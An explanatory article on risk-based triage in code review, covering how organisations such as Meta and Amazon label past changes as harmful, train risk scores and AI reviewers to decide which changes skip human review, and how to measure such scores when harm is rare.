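# Risk-based triage in code review: letting AI approve some changes and sending the rest to people

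## What human code review does and what triage changes

In code review, someone other than the author reads an edit to a program before it becomes part of the program. Google requires this for almost every edit its engineers make, however small, and many other companies and open-source projects have some version of it. Under risk-based triage, software estimates how dangerous each edit is and a language model reviews it. Edits that look safe are merged without a human reading them, and people review the rest. Organisations have adopted triage largely because AI coding tools now produce edits faster than engineers can read them.

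### The life of one change

The unit of review is a change, which is a proposed edit to a codebase (all the source code behind a product or a company) that the author submits as one package. It is called a diff by engineers at Meta and a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub. A change often touches several places in the code, and each contiguous block of edited lines is called a hunk.

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants orders over 50 euros to ship free. She edits the function that calculates the delivery fee, adds a test for it, and rewords a line on the checkout page. These edits form one change with three hunks. The shop's code stores prices in cents, but she has written the comparison as if they were in euros, so every order above 50 cents will ship free. When the automated tests run, her test passes because it has the same mistake.

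Review comes next. At Google the author uploads a snapshot of the change with a description, and the review tool shows how the new code differs from the old. She can go through automated comments before sending the change to one or more colleagues. They comment on particular lines, she uploads a revised version, and the exchange repeats until a reviewer marks the change "looks good to me". One such mark is enough by default, but the change also needs approval from an owner of that part of the codebase and from someone qualified in the style of the programming language. In most reviews one person covers all three roles. Reviewers check whether the change has proper tests, a sensible design, and code that works correctly and efficiently, though Google values review more for keeping code understandable than for catching errors. A reviewer who knows the shop's code might stop at the number 50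 and ask about the units, but one in a hurry might not.

Once the change is approved, its author "lands" it by merging it into the main codebase. At large companies, landed code does not reach every customer at once. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged release that starts with a "canary", a small first deployment that reveals problems early, and widens step by step while engineers watch the logs. If something breaks, they can "revert" the change, which means undoing it after it has landed. In the shop's case, a canary of one customer in a hundred would probably reveal the problem, because delivery-fee income from those customers would drop to almost nothing within the hour.

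An incident is a failure in production (the live system that customers use) serious enough for the organisation to record it formally. Meta calls one a SEV. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) gives the conditions for recording one: a product's core function fails and users have no workaround, many customers send in critical reports of the same problem, or something important goes wrong with privacy, security, pricing or billing. Reverts and incidents overlap only partly because, as Adams and colleagues point out, engineers sometimes revert a change as a precaution and sometimes repair a fault without anyone recording an incident.

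Human review is one barrier among several, with tests before it and a staged release after it. A change that skips human review still has to get past the others, but they catch some faults more easily than others. Missing delivery fees show up on a chart, while a customer database that outsiders can read may go unnoticed until somebody complains.

### What triage adds

Triage means using estimated risk to decide which changes a person must review. Triage software scores each change, summarizes it, and flags suspect hunks.

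The risk score estimates how likely a change is to cause the harm an organisation wants to prevent if it lands as written, or ranks the change against others by that likelihood. For Meta's Diff Risk Score, that harm is a production incident. Meta (2025) describes the score as the output of a language model that it trained further for this purpose and that takes in both the code and data about the change. Abreu and colleagues compare such a score with random selection. Holding back a random 10% of changes holds back, on average, 10% of the incidents, so a score is worth having if the 10% of changes it ranks as riskiest contain a far larger share.

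An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a change and comments on it, classifies it or approves it. The score and the AI reviewer are not sharply distinct, since Meta builds both on language models, but they produce different outputs. The score is a probability or a rank, which Meta's model has learned to assign from past changes that did or did not cause incidents. The AI reviewer describes the particular change, for example by noting that it removes unused code or contains a logic error.

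An organisation uses these outputs to decide whether a person looks at a change and where in the change that person looks. The score and the AI reviewer's verdict, together with any fixed rules the organisation adds, determine whether a person looks. To guide where they look, the summary describes what the change is supposed to do, and flags on particular hunks mark the lines that seem suspect. Meta has also used its score to direct reviewers' attention. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) report in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* that when a change ranks among the riskiest 5%, the review tool displays a warning and highlights the risky snippets, and the system assigns an extra reviewer.

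Triage decides whether a person reads a change and which part to flag for them, and either decision can go wrong separately. If triage marks the free-delivery change as low-risk, nobody reads it before it is merged. If triage sends it to a person but flags the reworded line on the checkout page, the reviewer focuses on the wrong part.

### Four outcomes of the first decision

A hypothetical organisation handles 10,000 changes a month, 100 of them harmful. Its triage marks 6,000 changes as low-risk and approves them automatically, including 12 harmful ones. People review the other 4,000, which include the remaining 88 harmful changes.

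| | Marked low-risk, no person reviews it before landing | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful change** | False low: 12 | Rightly sent: 88 |
| **Harmless change** | Rightly passed: 5,988 | False high: 3,912 |

A false low is a harmful change that triage marked low-risk, and a false high is a harmless change that it sent to a person. Reviewers see about 44 false highs for every harmful change, down from 99 harmless changes for every harmful one before triage.

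In this example, the 4,000 changes sent to reviewers include 88 harmful ones, whereas a random 4,000 would include about 40. About one in 45 of the changes sent to reviewers is harmful, compared with one in 500 of the low-risk changes. Reviewers have 60% fewer changes to read, but they probably save less than 60% of their time, because low-risk changes tend to be short and easy.

The 88 are the harmful changes that reach a human reviewer. The share of them that reviewers stop is the catch rate, and it is never safe to assume that this is 100%. Human reviewers would also have missed some of the other 12, so triage lets through fewer than 12 additional harmful changes a month, though the table doesn't show how many fewer.

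### Why organisations adopted it

The main reason for triage is the volume of code. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, significant lines of code per human-landed change grew by 105.9% in a year, while changes per developer per month grew by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase to agentic AI, meaning tools that carry out a whole coding task instead of completing a line at a time. Together, the two growth rates imply about three times as much code per developer, though this is a rough estimate because the figures may not cover the same set of changes. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Adams and colleagues work at Meta and are explaining why the company built RADAR, its system for approving and landing some changes without human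 review, so they have an interest in justifying it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account, by researchers with no stake in the company they studied. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, followed one unnamed business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. Compared with early 2025, the monthly volume of changes had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

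The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. He and colleagues also separated reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals. Reviews with a comment fell from about 39% of changes to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half. Nearly all of the decline was therefore in reviews that left some evidence that a person had thought about the code. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, and silently approved roughly twice as many.

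People who still waited for a proper review waited longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a human comment took at least about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall speed recovered only because more changes bypassed the review queue.

It is uncertain how well this company represents others. It put no limit on its engineers' spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their estimates as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human review is a result of triage, not a reason for it. The share of changes that were reverts declined slightly, which He and colleagues take only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Many defects do not lead to reverts,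 and the share of reverts does not show whether code is becoming harder to maintain.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern under looser rules. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,535 pull requests that five AI coding agents had produced on GitHub by June 2025. One developer in their data submitted 164 changes in three days with an agent's help, after submitting 176 in about three years without it. The agents' changes were structurally simpler, so these counts overstate the gain in output. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people made together with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. The paper suggests that many of these were easy tasks, in which case the lack of review may have done little harm.

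*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at open-source repositories for AI research and development, and counts a change as reviewed if someone other than the author gave it a formal review. Changes with traceable AI use usually had a lower review rate than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, including those with no sign of AI. The paper suggests that this is more likely because reviewers paid less attention than because the code was cleaner and needed fewer comments. That explanation fits what He and colleagues saw inside a company.

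If so, triage should be compared with how review works in practice, not with a careful engineer reading every change. Busy reviewers already ration their attention, and an approval without comments doesn't show whether the reviewer judged the change safe or just had too many others to review. Triage makes this rationing explicit, so an organisation can measure and debate it. He and colleagues recommend something similar, that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

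An organisation that takes the advice has three questions to answer. How will it judge risk, including what harm the score should predict? What happens to the changes it misjudges, especially the 12 false lows that no one reads before they land? When a person reviews one of the other 4,000, do they look where the summary and flags direct them, and is the fault there?

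## Choosing the harm to predict and labelling past changes

Developers train a risk score on past changes labelled harmful or harmless, so the score predicts whatever the labels record. If the labels mark changes that engineers reverted, the score estimates the chance of a revert, whether or not the change would harm customers. An organisation therefore has to decide which outcome to predict before it chooses a model.

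Suppose the free-delivery change is merged, the shop loses a day of delivery fees, and an engineer fixes the fault by replacing 50 with 5,000 in a new change. The original change counts as harmless under revert labels, because nobody undid it, but as harmful under incident labels if the shop records the loss as an incident. A search that works backwards from the fix would probably find the original change. Its author would have called it safe if someone had asked her on the day.

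### Four outcomes to choose from

Recorded incidents, the outcome Meta chose, come closest to the harm that most organisations want to prevent. At Amazon's Prime Video, engineers must write a report after an incident and link the changes responsible. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues used these reports as labels and found that about 5% of changes reaching production led to a recorded incident. They started from 377 reports, concentrated on the 40 software packages with the most culprits, and kept only changes they could tie to an incident with high confidence. That left 149 harmful changes, which is few for training a model. A change gets this label only after something has visibly failed and somebody has traced the cause. The labels also leave out failures too small to record, and Kurup and colleagues acknowledge that some faulty changes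 at Prime Video never get a report.

Reverts are easier to collect, since the version-control system (the software that stores a codebase's history) already records them. They also tend to happen soon after the change, because undoing a change gets harder once other changes build on it. Teams that revert at the first alarm will have many more reverts than teams that prefer to fix the fault with a new change. The labels therefore include changes reverted only as a precaution and miss every fault that engineers fixed without reverting.

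Tracing bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs gives far more labels. In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues studied ten open-source projects in which this method marked 17% to 28% of changes as harmful. Most of those bugs are unlikely to have been serious, given how rare incidents are at Prime Video. A change gets this label only after someone has noticed, reported and fixed the bug, which can take years. Bugs that nobody fixes produce no label, and a misspelt error message counts as much as an outage.

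The fourth option is to ask people how severe a change's consequences could be. An organisation can have an answer the same day, on any rating scale and for as many changes as it will pay someone to judge. Cabral and colleagues mention a study by Shihab and colleagues that used developers' own judgements of which changes were risky. People can consider harms that have not happened yet, but their judgements leave out any harm they fail to notice, just as the shop's developer did not notice that her prices were in cents. Once triage is running, reviewers also judge only the changes it sends them, which causes problems when the organisation retrains the score.

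Incidents seem the best of the four for deciding which changes may skip human review, provided an organisation has enough of them. The hypothetical organisation has 100 harmful changes a month, so it could collect 1,200 labels a year if every one caused a recorded incident. A smaller company might have only a dozen, and would have to rely on traced bug fixes despite their errors.

### How SZZ traces a bug to its source

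The standard tracing method is the SZZ algorithm, which takes its name from the initials of its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller (2005), in *When Do Changes Induce Fixes?* In the shop's case, the free-delivery change lands on 3 March with the line `if order_total > 50`. On 5 March a colleague rewords the comment above that line. On 10 March someone files bug report 812, saying that small orders ship free. On 12 March an engineer lands a change with the message "Fix bug 812", which corrects both the number and the comment. SZZ then works in four steps:

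1. Find the fix. The software looks for bug numbers and words such as "fix" in the messages attached to changes, and checks them against the bug database. It finds the change of 12 March.
2. List the old lines that the fix altered or deleted. Here these are the comparison and the comment.
3. Look up which change last wrote each line. The version-control tool Git has a command for this, `git blame`. The comparison leads to 3 March and the comment to 5 March.
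4. Set aside changes that landed after the bug report, unless there is other evidence against them, for instance that they were failed attempts at the same fix. Both candidates landed before 10 March, so both get the label "harmful".

One of the two labels is right. Precision, the share of labelled changes that introduced a bug, is therefore 50%. Recall, the share of bug-introducing changes that received a label, is 100%. If someone had re-indented the file on 7 March, Git would attribute both lines to the re-indentation, SZZ would label only that change, and precision and recall would both be zero.

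Researchers have since built variants that ignore comments, formatting, merges, and restructuring that doesn't change the program's behaviour. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues (2021) tested nine implementations on 1,115 fixes whose developers had identified the change that introduced the bug in the commit message. The basic algorithm had a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.39. With the date rule switched on, the most precise variant, which keeps only the latest candidate, had a precision of 0.73 but a recall of 0.57.

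Results on the Linux kernel were no better. Since 2013, its developers have labelled fixes with the change that introduced the bug. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested six algorithms against 76,046 of these pairs, and all six had precision and recall between 0.40 and 0.60. Some of the failures are inherent in the method. More than 17% of the fixes only added lines, so there was no old line to trace. The fix for a forgotten permission check can be like this, because it may only need to insert the check. In over 13% of cases, the fix and the change that introduced the bug had no file in common. In one example from the paper, a change altered a constant used in several files, each of which then needed a unit conversion, but missed one of the files. The fix added the conversion there, and that file's history does not lead back to the altered constant.

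Those tests gave the algorithms real bug fixes, but finding the fixes is also unreliable. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with SZZ*, checked 38 Apache Software Foundation projects and found that only about half of the changes SZZ identified as bug fixes were bug fixes, and that SZZ missed about a fifth of the real ones. One cause was that people file improvement requests as bugs. For every issue correctly filed as a bug, 0.74 were wrongly filed as bugs. *Labelling Bug-Fixing Commits with Local Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) points out that such mistakes carry over into every label SZZ produces. If half the supposed fixes are wrong and tracing the rest has a precision of 0.39, only about a fifth of the final labels are right. This is a rough figure, since the two rates come from different projects.

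Wrong labels don't always make a model less accurate. In predicting faulty files, Herbold and colleagues found that wrong labels in the training data made no significant difference, but that wrong labels in the test data could change the measured results considerably. For models that score individual changes, *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that errors from one SZZ variant significantly reduced accuracy, while errors from two others, including the basic algorithm, had little effect. An organisation with limited time for checking labels by hand should probably spend it on the changes it uses to test the score.

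Language models have recently made tracing much more accurate. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) gave a coding agent the fix and the history of the files the fix changed. The agent turned the fix into short search strings and looked for them in earlier changes. On Linux data it reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.81, against 0.54 for the 2005 algorithm and 0.64 for the best method of 2025. In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) let the agent Claude Code search whole repositories for the source of 79 bugs in Java code. It scored 0.77, against 0.39 for basic SZZ, and each search cost about 17 US cents.

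In 22 of the 79 cases, at least one of the agent's three attempts disagreed with the developers' own label. Kondo and colleagues examined each of these cases and found that the agent was wrong in six and the developers in seven. The other nine had no single clear answer, some because people could reasonably disagree about whether a slowdown or a code checker's warning is a bug. After the researchers corrected or removed the doubtful labels, the agent's score rose to 0.94. That score is probably too high, because they rechecked only the cases where the agent had disagreed and would have missed any wrong label it agreed with.

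### When several changes could be to blame

In four of the nine unclear cases, an earlier change had introduced a fault that had no effect until a later change used the code in a new way. Kondo and colleagues ran the same input before and after the later change, and the program failed only after it. Developers had sometimes blamed the first change and sometimes the second. For triage, it is better to label the second change as harmful, since landing it caused the harm. However, a reviewer might have found the fault more easily in the first change, which contained the faulty lines.

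Changes that land close together make attribution even harder. The hypothetical organisation lands 10,000 changes a month, or about 14 an hour around the clock. If it releases once an hour and delivery fees collapse after the noon release, any of those 14 changes could be the cause. An engineer in a hurry may revert the whole batch, which under revert labels produces one correct label and 13 false ones. If she reverts only the most suspicious change and the fees happen to recover for another reason, a harmless change may get the label while the harmful one counts as safe. Sometimes two changes cause harm only in combination, as when one developer switches the stored prices from cents to euros while another adds a rule written in cents.

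Testing the suspect changes one at a time settles many of these cases, but it takes hours, and engineers may not want to do it once the service is running again. Prime Video had experts confirm the link between report and change for all its 2024 cases and dropped the uncertain ones. The remaining labels are more accurate, though they probably over-represent faults with a simple cause.

### Waiting for the label

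Nobody can label a change harmless on the day it lands, because a bug may take time to turn up. *IRJIT* (2022), a paper on predicting defects, explains that developers of a risk score usually set a waiting period. They label a change "harmful" as soon as a bug turns up and "harmless" if the period ends without one, though the "harmless" label may later prove wrong.

Cabral and colleagues measured how long the bugs took to be found. The delays ranged from one day to 4,210 days (about eleven and a half years), and the median ranged from 15 days in one project to 416.5 in another. Eight of the ten projects had a median below or not far above 90 days, and they chose 90 days as the waiting period. They rejected a longer one because code and working habits change, so old examples can make a model less accurate on new changes. If anything, the measured delays are too short, because they include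 only bugs found before the data ended.

If the hypothetical organisation had similar delays, then 90 days after a month's changes landed, about 50 of the 100 harmful ones would be labelled correctly. The other 50 would be among the 9,950 changes labelled harmless. They would make up only half a percent of that group and hardly affect its average, but the score would be built from only half of the examples of harm, without the faults that take longest to surface. Incidents usually surface faster than ordinary bugs, so an organisation that predicts incidents should mislabel fewer harmful changes.

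### What incident labels miss

Some harmful changes never cause an incident, or cause one too late for the label to be useful. Suppose a change to the shop's website removes the check that stops customers from opening each other's invoices. Until somebody exploits or reports the hole, the change is labelled harmless, possibly for years. Risse and Böhme mention an SZZ variant for security bugs that traces each line back to its earliest version, because such bugs often date from early in the life of the code.

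Slow data corruption also leaves little trace at first. If a rounding error stores the wrong tax on one order in fifty, the shop may not discover it until its accountant closes the year's books. By then, hundreds of changes have touched the same code, and the backups may contain the wrong figures too.

Incident labels can miss changes that make code hard to maintain, because an incident may never be traced to them. For example, a developer copies the delivery-fee calculation into a third file to save time. A year later a colleague updates two of the copies, overlooks the third, and causes an outage. Her change is labelled harmful, while the change that added the third copy is labelled safe. This gap matters most where review serves mainly to keep code understandable, as at Google. A score trained on incidents contains almost no information about that benefit, and could mark as low-risk the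 very changes that review would have made easier to understand.

Because of these omissions, the invoice change is labelled safe in the training data, which makes similar changes more likely to be scored as safe. More incident data will not correct this. The organisation needs labels from another source, such as security reviews or fixes for known security bugs, or a rule that sends certain kinds of change to a person whatever their score.

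### Probability and size of the harm

A yes-or-no label also hides how bad the harm was. A score trained on such labels estimates the probability of harm, whereas the organisation cares about expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the loss if the harm occurs. The two can rank changes in opposite orders, as with these invented figures for the shop:

| | Styling change | Payments change |
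|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | 20% | 1% |
| Loss if harm occurs | €500 | €200,000 |
| Expected loss | €100 | €2,000 |
| Rank by probability | 1 | 2 |
| Rank by expected loss | 2 | 1 |

The styling change rearranges the product page and has a one-in-five chance of breaking the layout on some phones, which would lose the shop a few sales and take an hour to fix. The payments change alters how the shop retries failed card payments and might charge thousands of customers twice. If a team has time to review only one change and ranks them by probability, it reviews the styling change and lets the payments change through, even though the expected loss from the payments change is 20 times as large.

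The loss figures are guesses, but they can be useful without being accurate. The payments change ranks first as long as its failure would cost more than €10,000, so the guess of €200,000 could be nearly 20 times too high without changing the order. An estimate can start from what the code does, how many customers depend on it and how quickly engineers could undo the damage. The timing of a failure also affects the loss. Kurup and colleagues built their model because a fault at Prime Video is much harder to contain during a live football match.

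Incident labels set a minimum size for harm, but above that minimum a ten-minute outage counts the same as a week of double charges. Training a model to predict the loss directly would avoid this, but a handful of very expensive incidents would dominate the data, and most organisations have too few of them to learn from. It is probably more practical to estimate the probability of harm from past changes and have people assign a rough loss to each part of the codebase. The incident record doesn't cover the invoice hole, so people would have to estimate its probability as well.

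## Scoring a change with a model trained on past incidents

Once an organisation has labelled its past changes, it can train a model on them to score new ones. The oldest models use a few facts about each change, such as its size and how well the author knows the code, while newer ones use the code itself.

### From risky files to risky changes

Early researchers in defect prediction estimated which files or modules were likely to contain bugs. In 2000, Audris Mockus and David Weiss at Bell Labs instead estimated the risk of each requested change to a telephone switch's software. Their measures included how many subsystems and files the change touched and how many lines it added. They found that experienced programmers were less likely to introduce defects.

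In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), Kamei, Shihab, Mockus and colleagues applied the idea to individual changes. They argued that a warning is most useful on the day of the change, while its author still remembers the reasoning. A warning about a whole file may come a year later, when it is hard to tell whose work is at fault. In the Mozilla browser project, as many as 155 developers had changed some files.

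The team used more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects, and described each change by 14 measures of five kinds:

- **Size:** lines added, lines deleted, and the length of the files beforehand.
- **Spread:** how many files, directories and subsystems the change touches, and how evenly the edits fall across the files.
- **Purpose:** whether the change fixes a bug, since fixes often introduce new bugs.
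- **File history:** how many developers have worked on the files, how recently, and in how many separate changes.
- **Author experience:** how many changes the author has made overall, recently, and in the same subsystem.

On average, the model marked 64% of the harmful changes as risky (its recall), and 34% of the changes it marked were harmful (its precision). In the open-source projects, where the researchers identified harmful changes by tracing back from bug fixes, about a fifth of changes were harmful. In one commercial project, where experts had traced the failures by hand, about 2.5% were harmful. Precision there was very low, though more than 20% better than random selection.

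### A logistic regression worked on one change

Kamei and colleagues used logistic regression, which multiplies each measure by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability. The table applies a logistic regression model with invented weights to the free-delivery change. The model uses the natural logarithm of one plus each count, because going from 5 lines to 50 matters more than going from 1,005 to 1,050.

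| Measure | Value | Value used | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | | −6.80 |
| Lines changed | 19 | ln 20 = 3.00 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| Files changed | 3 | ln 4 = 1.39 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Earlier incident in one of the files | yes | 1 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| Author's earlier changes to these files | 6 | ln 7 = 1.95 | −0.4 | −0.78 |
| **Total (z)** | | | | **−4.19** |

The probability of harm is 1 / (1 + e^−z), which is about 1.5% here. If the files had no earlier incident, it would be about 0.3%. The score would be the same if the developer had written the correct number, 5,000, instead of 50, because none of the measures depends on what the code does.

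*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) describes the models that Meta built from its incident records. In the regression, the strongest predictor by far was whether an earlier change that caused an incident had touched any of the same files. The next strongest were whether the change touched core services and how large it was.

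Some of the weights were awkward to explain. Changes with more reviewers and better-tested code had higher predicted risk, probably because engineers already test and review dangerous code more but still miss some problems. Developers who saw these weights in a tool could take them as advice to test less. Many of the candidate measures overlapped, so the team could replace the misleading ones with almost no loss of accuracy.

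### Meta's Diff Risk Score

A regression of this kind can hold back a change that only adds comments if the file has a bad record. It can also miss a dangerous line in a file with a clean record. Meta therefore tried language models. In the version Abreu and colleagues describe, the score comes from CodeLlama, a publicly available code model with 13 billion parameters.

Meta first trained the model further on the company's code and past internal changes, without any information about incidents, so that it learned how a change's title, test plan and edited lines usually fit together. The team then fine-tuned the model on examples that each contained those three parts of a change, followed by a 1 if the change had caused an incident and a 0 if it had not. The model learned to produce that digit.

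To score a new change, the software gives the model the same text without the digit and reads the probability of each possible next token (a word, a fragment of a word, or a digit). If "1" gets 0.3 and "0" gets 0.7, the raw score is 0.3. Abreu and colleagues decided against prompting a model to write out a risk score, because it might apply a different standard to each change and the scores would not be comparable.

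The raw score is far too high to use as a probability. Only 1,981 of the 855,282 training changes (0.23%) had caused incidents, and a model trained on that mixture could do well by always predicting 0, so the team resampled the data to five harmless changes for every harmful one. As a result, an average change should get a raw score of about one in six, although its real chance of causing an incident is about one in 430. A raw score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of only about 1.2%, assuming the model is otherwise accurate.

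Resampling does not affect how changes rank by risk, however, so Meta can use percentiles instead. Adams and colleagues explain that a P5 cut-off admits only the lowest-risk 5% of changes, and a P50 cut-off admits the lowest-risk half. RADAR uses cut-offs like these to determine which changes may land without human review.

Abreu and colleagues tested six models on 181,052 later changes from one part of Meta, of which 305 caused incidents. The table gives the share of incidents whose changes each model would have held back.

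| Model | Riskiest 5% held back | Riskiest 10% held back | Riskiest 50% held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, a smaller language model fine-tuned on risk labels | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| 34-billion-parameter model, not fine-tuned on risk | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on risk | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
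| 13-billion-parameter model trained on past changes, not fine-tuned on risk | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on risk | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

For the two large models without fine-tuning, the researchers trained a separate small classifier on the model's internal representation of each change. Both did worse than a regression based on about a dozen measures, so general knowledge of code was not enough. Fine-tuned models did better than the regression, and the smaller model's training on past changes more than made up for its size. When the smaller model was tested on another part of Meta that it had not been trained on, holding back 10% of changes would have stopped 39.4% of 160 incidents, compared with 26.3% for the regression in use there.

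The best model's advantage is largest among the riskiest changes. When the riskiest 10% of changes are held back, it covers about 44 more of the 305 incidents than the regression does. At 50%, the difference is about 12, which could be chance. Automatic approval depends on the low-risk end of the ranking, where the half of changes that the best model scored as safest still contained 11.5% of the incidents. The hypothetical organisation does slightly better, with 12% of its harmful changes among the lowest-risk 60%, but it also uses an AI reviewer and possibly fixed rules.

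### Relaxing code freezes

Meta built its score for code freezes rather than for review. It used to stop engineers from landing changes during holidays, weekends and major events, when an incident would affect more users or fewer engineers would be on duty. At first, engineers needed an exception to land anything. Later, experts in each area listed the folders they considered dangerous, and Meta blocked changes only in those folders or held them until the engineer justified them.

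Mockus and colleagues tested the experts' lists on past data. The lists would have held back 27.3% of changes, which had caused 38% of incidents. Holding back the same number of changes, a regression that scored files would have caught the changes behind 56% of incidents, and one that scored whole changes would have caught those behind 60.8%. When the models held back less than a fifth of changes, scoring files worked about as well as scoring whole changes. Much of the regression's accuracy therefore comes from the files' past incidents, which can't predict the first serious fault in a file with a clean record.

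Meta used the file model during a three-day period of record traffic in July 2023. It held back 26% of changes, and engineers landed about a third of these anyway by giving an accepted reason. There were no major incidents, though three days is a short test. In the winter freeze of 2023, Meta used the model that scores whole changes and held back 16%. Compared with the previous winter, engineers landed 42% more changes and there were 52% fewer incidents, so incidents per landed change fell by about two thirds.

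That is a large improvement, but the comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed at Meta during the year could have contributed. Meta also reports that during a partner event in 2024 it landed more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would once have blocked, with "minimal production impact", but it gives no incident count.

Letting a change land during a relaxed freeze is also less risky than approving it automatically, because the change has still been through ordinary code review. Meta's freeze results therefore show that the score can pick out changes that are fairly safe after a person has reviewed them, but not how safe those changes would have been without that review.

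### Measuring a score when harm is rare

Accuracy, the share of changes that a model classifies correctly, is almost useless here. If 1% of changes are harmful, a model that labels every change harmless is 99% accurate. Recall at a fixed share, the measure in Meta's table, is more informative. The organisation sets the share of changes it can hold back, then measures what share of all harmful changes is in that group.

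Precision then follows from simple arithmetic:

precision = recall × share of all changes that are harmful ÷ share held back

Adams and colleagues illustrate the Diff Risk Score with a model that marks 10% of changes as risky and catches 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The 60% is only an example, and is well above the 42.3% that Abreu and colleagues published. The next table applies this example to 10,000 changes at three rates of harm: those of Prime Video, the hypothetical organisation and Meta's test data.

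| Harmful changes in 10,000 | Held back | Harmful among them | Harmless among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| 100 (1%) | 1,000 | 60 | 940 | 6% |
| 17 (0.17%) | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 1% |

At the hypothetical organisation, 94 of every 100 changes held back would be harmless, so an engineer who investigated each one would usually find nothing wrong. The score would still be useful, because 6% of the changes held back would be harmful, which is six times the average rate. The 9,000 changes not held back would include 40 harmful ones, and reviewers would also miss some of the 60 harmful changes that were held back.

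The share of changes held back can understate the work involved, because the riskiest changes tend to be large. Kamei and colleagues measured effort by the number of lines modified and estimated the share of harmful changes reviewers would find with 20% of the effort needed to check everything. Reviewers reading changes in order of predicted probability of harm would have found only 5% of the harmful changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, which is worse than reading at random. When the researchers ranked changes by predicted risk per modified line, these figures rose to 28% and 43%. An organisation short of reviewing time may prefer the second ranking, although it puts large, dangerous changes further down the list.

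Precision and recall depend only on how a score ranks changes and on the threshold the organisation sets. To weigh risk against the cost of failure, the organisation also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 2% of the changes scored at 2% should turn out to be harmful. If the payments change's real risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, its expected loss falls from €2,000 to €200. Percentiles don't show how likely a change is to cause harm, because every organisation has a riskiest 5% of changes, however safe its code is.

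An organisation can check calibration by grouping past changes by score and comparing each group's predicted rate of harmful changes with the actual rate. This takes a lot of data for low-risk changes, where calibration matters most for automatic approval. If the true rate is 0.2%, a group of 1,000 changes will contain two harmful ones on average, but about one such group in seven will contain none. Abreu and colleagues evaluated their models only on the share of incidents covered, so their results don't measure calibration.

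### Amazon's study

Kurup and colleagues wanted to score changes at Prime Video without using information about the author or the code's history, because data about individual developers raises privacy concerns and new projects have no history to learn from. They described each change with 28 features of three kinds. Code-level features cover the structure of the edited files, such as their length, nesting and number of functions. Change-level features measure the size of the edit. Qualitative features include the type of change and violations of coding style.

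Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model, worked out the first two kinds of feature and classified the type of change, while conventional code checkers counted the style violations. The researchers had started with a script for each programming language but found the scripts hard to maintain. On 60 samples, the language model's figures correlated at 0.73 with the scripts' figures, so they follow a similar pattern but are not exact. The researchers then trained a separate classifier using XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

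The classifier's recall averaged 0.83 and its F1 score averaged 0.81 across the Prime Video data and ApacheJIT, a public collection of changes from Apache projects. On the Prime Video data alone, recall was 0.788 and precision was 0.926, so the classifier marked about 127 of the 2,980 changes as risky, including about 117 of the 149 harmful ones. It covered 79% of the harmful changes by holding back about 4% of all changes, whereas Meta's best model covered 42% by holding back 10%.

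Much of that large gap probably comes from the selection of clear-cut harmful changes and from how the researchers split the data. They divided the changes into ten parts without regard to date and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine, so it could learn from changes made after the ones it was scoring. The 149 harmful changes appear to come from only 100 code reviews, so closely related changes may have ended up in both the training and the test data. Kurup and colleagues at one point describe the Prime Video figures as results on held-out production data from 2024, but the figures exactly match the averages from the ten-part test. The team lists a test on later changes and a trial run during live events as future work.

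The researchers also removed groups of features to see which ones mattered on the Prime Video data:

| Features used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.846 |
| All except code-level | 0.781 |
| All except change-level | 0.848 |
| All except qualitative | 0.832 |
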